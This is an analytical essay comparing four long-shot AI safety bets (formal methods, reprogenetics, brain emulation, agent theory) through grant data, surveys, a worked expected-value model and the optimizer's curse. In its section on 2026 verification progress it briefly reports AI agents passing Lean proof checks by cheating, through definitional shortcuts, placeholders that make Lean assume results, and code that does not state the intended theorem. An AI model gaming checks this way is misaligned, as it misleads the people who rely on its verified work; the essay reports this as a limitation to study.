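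In the real round, both kinds of bet competed for the same money. Four recipients work on agent theory: the Agent Foundations Field Network, Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory, John Wentworth and the Eisenstat Research Program. Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, works on technology that reprogenetics could use. The recommenders worked in three tracks, and the fund added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's.

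| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agent-theory recipients | $449,000 | $547,000 | $0 | $239,000 | $1,235,000 |
| Ovelle Bio | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |

The Main Track gave more to one egg company, Ovelle, than to all four theory recipients combined, and the Freedom Track gave Ovelle nothing. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the Ovelle grant. Only one other grant of the about 90 on the published list drew such an objection. The six people on the Main Track included Nate Soares, who favours amplification, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. The fund doesn't publish each person's figures, so outsiders can't tell whether either backed Ovelle.

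If the process works as intended, the last dollar given to each of a recommender's favourite projects should do about equal good, and the sizes of the grants mostly reflect how quickly each project runs out of good uses for money. In the invented example, theory got 50% more than reprogenetics, yet the last dollar did equal good in both. So although agent theory received about twice as much money as reprogenetics, this doesn't show that it is worth twice as much. The curves themselves would be much more informative. Recommenders are free to publish their own, with other people's identities and applicants' secrets removed.

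The totals don't measure average opinion either. The fund says its system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. That is sensible for long-shot bets, which a committee would seldom agree on, but it means a single enthusiast can produce a large grant. Applicants also got higher scores if they accepted part of their money as a promise to match other people's donations. A unit of value on a recommender's curve can include freedom, fairness and anything else the recommender cares about, so it isn't equivalent to a percentage point of risk.

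Coverage was uneven too. The published list includes $220,000 for the Topos Institute, a centre for the kind of mathematics used in ARIA's formal methods programme, but no project that is plainly about brain emulation. Only projects that apply get a curve, so emulation might be missing because nobody wanted to fund it or because no emulation project applied.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an expected budget of $2–4 million, compared with an expected $10–20 million for the largest track of the main round. Only the new round's own recommenders, chosen for their expertise in the subject, would review its applications. An organisation could apply to both rounds, but only with distinct projects run by different teams. The money for both rounds comes from Tallinn, but an enhancement project in the new round no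 longer competes directly with an agent-theory group in the main one.

The comparison between the bets now takes place when someone decides how much money each round will get. The fund also opened rounds for climate change and animal welfare, each with the same expected budget of $2–4 million. Three equal budgets look more like a decision to try some new areas than an estimate of what the next dollar would do in each, and the fund says it wants to diversify. Specialist recommenders should be better at telling good stem-cell projects from bad ones, as Li found for medical grants, but they aren't asked whether the money should have gone to mathematicians instead.

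Within the enhancement round, reprogenetics and emulation may compete. Benson-Tilsen, one of several recommenders, set out what he hoped to fund in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026). He judges projects by how much he expects them to speed up strong amplification, and thinks reprogenetics is the most likely to work. He writes that he wouldn't want to support emulation unless he changed his mind about its safety. He makes these judgements as the founder of a reprogenetics organisation, though he invites applicants to argue with him and doesn't have the final say. The round's recommendations were due by the end of November 2026.

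### Asking researchers

Surveys could cover more bets than one donor does. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress extra funding would bring. That field includes formal verification and some theory but not gene editing or brain scanning, so the survey can't help someone choose between a mathematical bet and a biological one.

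Ratings of this kind are also a poor way to judge long shots. Suppose a specialist rates a long-shot bet 5 out of 5 for importance and 1 out of 5 for progress, and an ordinary project 3 for both. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the long shot and 9 for the ordinary project. But the specialist may believe that each step up in importance means ten times as much benefit, while each step up in progress only doubles the chance of success. The long shot is then 100 times as important and a quarter as likely to work, so it is worth 25 times as much. A five-point scale cannot show differences that large, and the case for long-shot bets depends on them.

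The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a long catalogue of research programmes, does not rate the programmes and leaves readers to decide what success would be worth. It lists roughly how many people work on each one and what it assumes about the problem. Head counts help in estimating marginal value, but they do not show whether a programme has only three staff because it is neglected or because it is hopeless.

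In 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare the value of nine AI safety grants that the foundation Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. They estimated how many times as valuable one grant was as another. If someone says that A is worth ten times B, and B is worth five times C, she should also say that A is worth 50 times C. Asking her about A and C directly shows whether her answers are consistent. Unlike a five-point scale, ratios have no upper limit, so they can express the belief that one project is worth a thousand times as much as another. The researchers disagreed widely, even though the grants had already been made and were all in one field. They would probably disagree more if asked to compare research in mathematics with research in genetics.

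AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers in 2024. Few of them thought that current research was on course to solve alignment before AI became as capable as people. Doubt about mainstream research appears to be common among the people who do it, but they can't use a survey of attitudes to decide which alternative to pursue, such as mathematical proofs or embryo selection.

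A 2017 paper by Daniel Eth compares three ways of reaching human-level AI: designing it from scratch, borrowing loosely from the brain, and emulating a particular person's brain. Eth argued that the world would be better off if emulation came first, and looked for technology that would make this more likely, such as tiny probes for recording from neurons. Borrowing loosely from the brain seemed the most dangerous approach, because the resulting AI could be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a person's compassion. Benson-Tilsen has a similar fear about emulation projects that only partly succeed. Eth ranked the outcomes but gave no probabilities, which an expected-value comparison would need. Even if it would be best for emulation to come first, funding it could be a poor use of money if extra funding would hardly change the odds of that happening.

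### Who has compared what

The table leaves out the attempts that don't put a figure on any of the four bets.

| Attempt | What the numbers measure | Formal methods | Amplification | Emulation | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Share of the credit if AI turns out okay | No | Only together with emulation and a halt | Only together with amplification and a halt | Indirectly |
| Benson-Tilsen's table | His guesses about each method | No | Yes | Yes | No |
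| Benson-Tilsen's formula | Risk avoided by starting sooner | No | Yes | No | No |
| SFF, 2025 | Dollars, based on unpublished marginal values | Barely | Yes | No | Yes |
| SFF enhancement round, 2026 | The same | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Ratings of importance and progress | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Amplification appears most often in these comparisons, largely because Benson-Tilsen tends to write down his guesses. Formal methods and the biological bets are rarely compared with each other. ARIA, which spends the most on formal methods, chose its programme's director and subject before the projects, so selecting the projects never required comparing formal methods with biological research.

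When a pessimist says that her bet has the highest expected value, she is therefore probably reporting an overall impression. She may have good reasons for each part of it, but she hasn't shared a numerical comparison of all four bets. This makes it easier for her training to influence the ranking without her noticing. Writing down a probability for each bet would help her notice which ones she hadn't considered, such as reprogenetics if she is a mathematician.

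One could combine the partial comparisons from the two grant rounds by multiplying them. For example, if the 2025 recommenders valued a dollar for agent theory twice as much as a dollar for reprogenetics, and the 2026 recommenders valued a dollar for reprogenetics five times as much as a dollar for emulation, then theory would be worth ten times as much as emulation. But this works only if both groups judged value by the same standard. The first group included people who cared most about freedom or fairness, while at least one member of the second was measuring progress towards more intelligent humans.

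## A worked comparison and what it depends on

The partial comparisons aren't enough to rank all four bets, but an example can show what a ranking would depend on. All the probabilities in it are made up, and readers can substitute their own.

A bet averts catastrophe only if three things go right. The research has to work, which here means that it would produce what its backers promise if they had unlimited time. It has to be ready before superhuman AI arrives. People then have to use it, and use it well enough to prevent the catastrophe. So

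chance of success = works × used × ready in time

Here "used" is the chance that people use the result once they have it. The products rank the bets by both expected value and marginal value if success on any of the bets would remove the same amount of danger, the bets have equal numbers of staff, and one more ordinary person would raise each bet's chance of success by the same proportion.

It helps to leave time out at first:

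| Bet | Works | Used | Works × used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Reprogenetics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Agent theory | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

The biological bets get much higher chances of working because they start from clever people and working brains, which already exist, whereas nobody knows whether anyone can write down what a superhuman AI must never do. "Used" means different things in different rows. For formal methods, developers would have to keep powerful AI behind the guarantees that the methods provide. For reprogenetics, the people born through it would have to choose to work on alignment, solve it and get developers to accept the solution.

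The next table adds time. On short timelines, superhuman AI arrives within several years. The alternative is a pause of several decades.

| Bet | Ready, short timelines | Chance of success | Ready, long pause | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.009 |
| Reprogenetics | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
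| Agent theory | 0.15 | 0.0018 | 0.6 | 0.0072 |

The two mathematical bets rank highest on short timelines, but a long pause moves the two biological bets to the top. The pause triples the value of formal methods and multiplies the value of reprogenetics by 60.

Someone unsure which future to expect should weight each column by its probability. Reprogenetics then overtakes formal methods once the chance of a long pause exceeds about 1.8%, and emulation overtakes formal methods at about 14%. A pessimist can therefore be 95% sure there will be no pause and still rank reprogenetics first, because about three-quarters of its expected value comes from the 5% chance of a pause.

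Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, also separates how likely a timeline is from how much good someone could do if it came true. It argues that the value of success depends on the timeline too. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it happens around 2045. Adjustments of this size would not offset a sixtyfold difference.

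### How much skill justifies the weaker bet

Suppose someone would be *s* times as productive in the weaker bet as in the stronger one. She is right to choose the weaker bet if

*s* > value of the stronger bet ÷ value of the weaker bet

On short timelines, reprogenetics is worth 0.0015 and formal methods 0.003, so a biologist should stay in biology if she would be more than twice as productive there. With a long pause, formal methods are worth 0.009 and reprogenetics 0.09, so a verification expert should stay in her own field only if she would be more than ten times as productive there. If the chance of a pause is 10%, formal methods are worth 0.0036 and reprogenetics 0.01035, and the expert should stay only if she would be more than about 2.9 times as productive in her own field.

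Most biologists would pass the first test, since a biologist who has never verified a program would probably be far less than half as useful at verification. A verification expert who moved to a stem-cell laboratory might pass even the tenfold test in her first year, when she could do little there. A donor, however, can hire trained people in either field, so she should follow the table even where the specialists she pays should ignore it.

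But the expert's advantage shrinks as she learns, and timelines determine how long she has to learn. Suppose she could become as good at genetics as she is at verification after five years of study. With 30 years left, she would get 25 useful years in a bet worth ten times as much, so she should retrain. Now suppose a biologist has only six years before superhuman AI arrives, and learning verification would take four. She could spend two years on a verification bet worth 0.003 or six years on a biology bet worth 0.0015, and the six years in biology would do more good. Prior expertise therefore matters more when timelines are short and less if a long pause extends them. A pessimist who stays in her old field because she expects superhuman AI very soon may be calculating expected value correctly.

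### What the simple version hides

The four bets have staffs of different sizes. Suppose that a 1% increase in staff raises every bet's value by the same percentage. One more person is a bigger percentage of a small staff, so the value a new person adds is proportional to the bet's value divided by the number of people already working on it. If 500 people work on emulation and 25 on agent theory, then after a long pause a recruit would do six times as much good in agent theory as in emulation, even though emulation as a whole is worth more than three times as much.

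The table also gives "used" the same chance in both futures, which is probably wrong. A world that could agree on a long pause could perhaps also agree to run powerful AI only with formal guarantees. Raising that chance from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the figure for formal methods after a pause to 0.018, still a fifth of the figure for reprogenetics.

Subtracting possible harm, as in the earlier sum for emulation, could matter more than either correction. Suppose success with any bet would lower the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. On short timelines, emulation is worth 0.03 points (0.0006 × 50). If there is a 5% chance that a half-finished emulation project would help AI developers enough to raise the risk by one point, the expected harm is 0.05 points and the net value is −0.02 points. After a long pause, the benefit is 1.2 points, and the same harm would hardly matter.

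Reprogenetics could also do harm if the more intelligent people it produced went into AI research, but they would have to grow up first, so on short timelines they would arrive too late to help or to do much harm. Partial results from emulation research, however, could be useful to an AI company many years before a finished emulation was useful to anyone.

### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

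Small probabilities are hard to check against experience. If 100 bets like formal methods on short timelines each had a 0.3% chance of success, there would be a 74% chance that all of them failed. If each had a 0.06% chance, the figure for emulation, there would be a 94% chance that all of them failed. A hundred failures in a row would therefore barely help anyone tell a 0.3% chance from one five times smaller, and nobody will see that many such bets or see the same bet repeated.

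How an estimator divides up a problem also affects the answer. The 0.3 for the use of reprogenetics covers at least three steps, and someone who gave each a 50% chance would get 0.125. The value after a long pause would then fall from 0.09 to 0.0375, even though no one had learned anything new about genetics.

Errors in the three inputs also multiply. If each input is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about seven, and the ratio between two bets by about fifteen. Someone with no other information would then give formal methods about a 60% chance of being the better bet on short timelines, where it has a twofold lead over reprogenetics, and reprogenetics about an 80% chance after a pause, where it has a tenfold lead.

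The bet with the highest estimated value is also disproportionately likely to be one whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased. Builders who bid for contracts have the same problem, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost.

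When a donor picks the highest estimate among four equally good options with independent errors, that estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 1.03 standard deviations of the error. Suppose all four bets would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest estimate will average about 0.9 points, so the donor will expect nearly twice what she gets.

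The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen on merit. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the estimator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 given in their original paper. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If someone overestimates the danger that every bet would avert, for example, all four estimates rise together.

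*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option that looks best is still the best pick despite the curse, though the donor will be too optimistic about it. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects came from the same distribution, but half the estimates had errors four times as large as the rest. The project with the highest estimate was one of the uncertain ones 93% of the time, and a donor who ignored those entirely would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

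Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, and to pull the shakier ones further:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess, where α = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*t*)²)

Here *e* is the spread of the errors and *t* is the spread of the true values. Suppose a donor's prior guess for any bet is 0.1 points and *t* is 0.3. She estimates formal methods at 0.5 points with an error of 0.15, and emulation at 0.9 with an error of 0.6. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the adjusted estimates are 0.42 for formal methods and 0.26 for emulation, which puts formal methods ahead.

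Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities for such a correction should come from. This is especially hard to answer for long-shot bets, because nobody knows the true value of even a few of them, and without that nobody can know how widely the true values are spread.

The people who know enough to estimate a bet are also usually its backers. Suppose each backer is slightly generous and raises each of the three inputs for their own bet by half. Someone who puts 0.45 instead of 0.3 would hardly seem biased, but the three increases multiply the product by about 3.4. On short timelines, the backers of reprogenetics and of agent theory would then each rank their own bet first, as the backers of formal methods already do. After a long pause, everyone would still rank reprogenetics first. Slight favouritism can therefore explain disagreement about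 which bet is best only where the bets are close.

### For and against writing the numbers down

With errors this large, someone might reasonably refuse to make such a table. In his 2023 essay, TsviBT gives probabilities for when superhuman AI will arrive, but he dislikes doing so because a single number mixes things he has thought about with things he hasn't, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in 15 years. It also leaves out the reasoning that would be useful to others, and people copy it from one another. A product of three such numbers leaves out even more, and a donor may remember that formal methods scored twice as high as reprogenetics but forget that the 0.05 was a guess.

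Another approach is to limit the weight of any one argument. A passage quoted in the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* describes "cluster thinking", in which a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. A donor who reasoned like this might treat the table as one consideration alongside expert opinion and the state of the laboratory work. This would protect her from absurd estimates, but it would also lead her to undervalue any long-shot bet that really is far better than the others.

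However, refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the errors. titotal points out that the optimizer's curse applies to any ranking with errors, including one based on gut feeling. A pessimist who calls her bet the most promising has still ranked it above the others, and without numbers her critics can't see which of her guesses to dispute.

The table may be most useful for finding out what people disagree about, even when they reject the same bet. Dalrymple and Benson-Tilsen both turned away from emulation, but their reasons affect different terms in the sum. Dalrymple doubted that emulations could learn, which lowers his estimate of the chance that the bet works, while Benson-Tilsen mainly fears the harm from partial success. If somebody built an emulated mouse that formed lasting memories, Dalrymple would have one less reason to reject the bet, but Benson-Tilsen would probably be more alarmed.

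The table also shows that some disagreements don't affect the ranking. If there is a long pause, reprogenetics ranks far above formal methods whether its chance of working is 0.5 or 0.25, so two donors who are certain of such a pause don't need to agree on that chance before they act.

### What changed in 2026

AI progress in 2026 affected formal methods most directly. Verified software had stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating-system core, and about three for CompCert, a verified compiler.

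AI can now do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem that Claude produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

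AI can also get proofs past the checker by cheating. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, and another in which auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Auditors can search for placeholders, but a proof of the wrong statement is harder to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 mathematics papers OpenAI released with Lean code in October had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

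The same post shows how easy it is to get a formal statement wrong. It gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when they failed to prove the statement. A safety specification that forbids too little is more dangerous, because the AI's plan may satisfy it even if the plan is unsafe, and the proof will then succeed.

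Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells help with both, but Ammann reaches much the same conclusion in her thesis for ARIA's programme, which funds tools to help people examine specifications and the assumptions behind them.

Suppose that the 0.05 for formal methods in the worked example was a 0.5 chance of getting the proofs multiplied by a 0.1 chance of getting the model and the specification right. If AI raises the chance of getting the proofs to 0.9, the total rises to 0.09, and even perfect provers couldn't take it above 0.1. Faster progress might also double the bet's chance of being ready on short timelines to 0.4. But Ammann thinks that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. If the chance of use falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the product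 is 0.0036, barely above the original 0.003, even though AI transformed the field's main activity during the year.

Agent theory also benefits when AI makes proofs easier to produce. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a single AI agent took about nine and a half hours, without web search, to derive theorems about what one component of a language model can compute. Lean later verified them. But *VALG* (2026), which concerns AI research on the theory of machine learning, notes that proof-finding systems generally take the statement to be proved as given and don't judge whether a revised version still answers the researcher's original question. That judgment is a large part of agent theory. A researcher in the field argues in *Agent foundations* that the work is neither quite mathematics, where theorems needn't describe anything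 real, nor quite science.

If an agent theorist spends 40% of her time on proofs and 60% on choosing definitions, a ten-year project would take six years if proofs took no time. That might raise the chance of being ready on short timelines from 0.15 to 0.25. The chance that the theory works needn't change, since making proofs easier doesn't correct a wrong definition.

Biology gains less from AI because experiments take time. *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), a digest of commentary on AI, reports a similar contrast between quick software checks and slow physical experiments. Suppose reprogenetics needs 5 years of laboratory work, 20 years for the children to grow up and 10 years for them to solve alignment. If AI halved the time for the laboratory work and the alignment research, the total would fall only from 35 years to 27.5.

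Recent timelines make that delay a bigger drawback. In Forethought's three scenarios, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If reprogenetics were ready in 2031 and the first child were born in 2032, that child would be 13 at the end of 2045, when the slowest scenario reaches full automation. TsviBT, by contrast, gave superhuman AI only a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years of 2023, partly because he thought language models mostly reuse concepts from their training data and don't form new ones as people do. AI's mathematical work in 2026 is evidence against this, but he had also predicted that models would look most impressive on tasks with a clear score, and writing machine-checked proofs is a very clear example of such a task.

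The fly model that Eon Systems presented in 2026 does little to change the prospects for emulation. It can't form long-term memories, which an emulation of a researcher would need, and a human brain is vastly larger than a fly's. More funding, such as the separate round for human enhancement, may help reprogenetics be ready after a pause, but it can't shorten the time children take to grow up.

Suppose that these timelines halve the chance that either biological bet is ready without a pause. The short-timeline figures become:

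| Bet | Works | Used | Ready | Chance of success | Before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0036 | 0.003 |
| Agent theory | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.0018 |
| Reprogenetics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

For staying in reprogenetics to be the right choice, a biologist now needs to be 4.8 times as productive there as in formal methods, up from 2 times. If the figures for a long pause are unchanged, reprogenetics still ranks first overall for anyone who gives such a pause more than about a 3.4% chance, up from 1.8%. A year of remarkable AI progress raises that threshold by less than two percentage points, and informed people could easily disagree by more than that about the chance that governments will agree to a pause.

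The table again assumes equal staffing, which has become less realistic for formal methods. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now pay for large proof projects, so one more proof writer adds little. Someone who can tell whether a specification captures what people mean by safety may add more than before, because far more proofs now depend on getting the specification right.

AI may also change the break-even calculation by making it easier to enter a field. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Previously, this could have required a long apprenticeship. Learning to verify proofs is a much smaller move than switching from mathematics to stem cells, but making it easier removes part of the advantage that proof specialists had over other mathematicians.

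Whether such help should make a specialist change bets depends on where it helps her most. Suppose a verification expert would be 15 times as productive in her own field as in reprogenetics. After a long pause, she would need only a tenfold advantage to justify staying in verification, so she should stay. If AI doubled her output as a beginner in reprogenetics, her advantage would fall to 7.5 and she should move. If it also doubled her output in verification, her advantage would still be 15 and she should stay.
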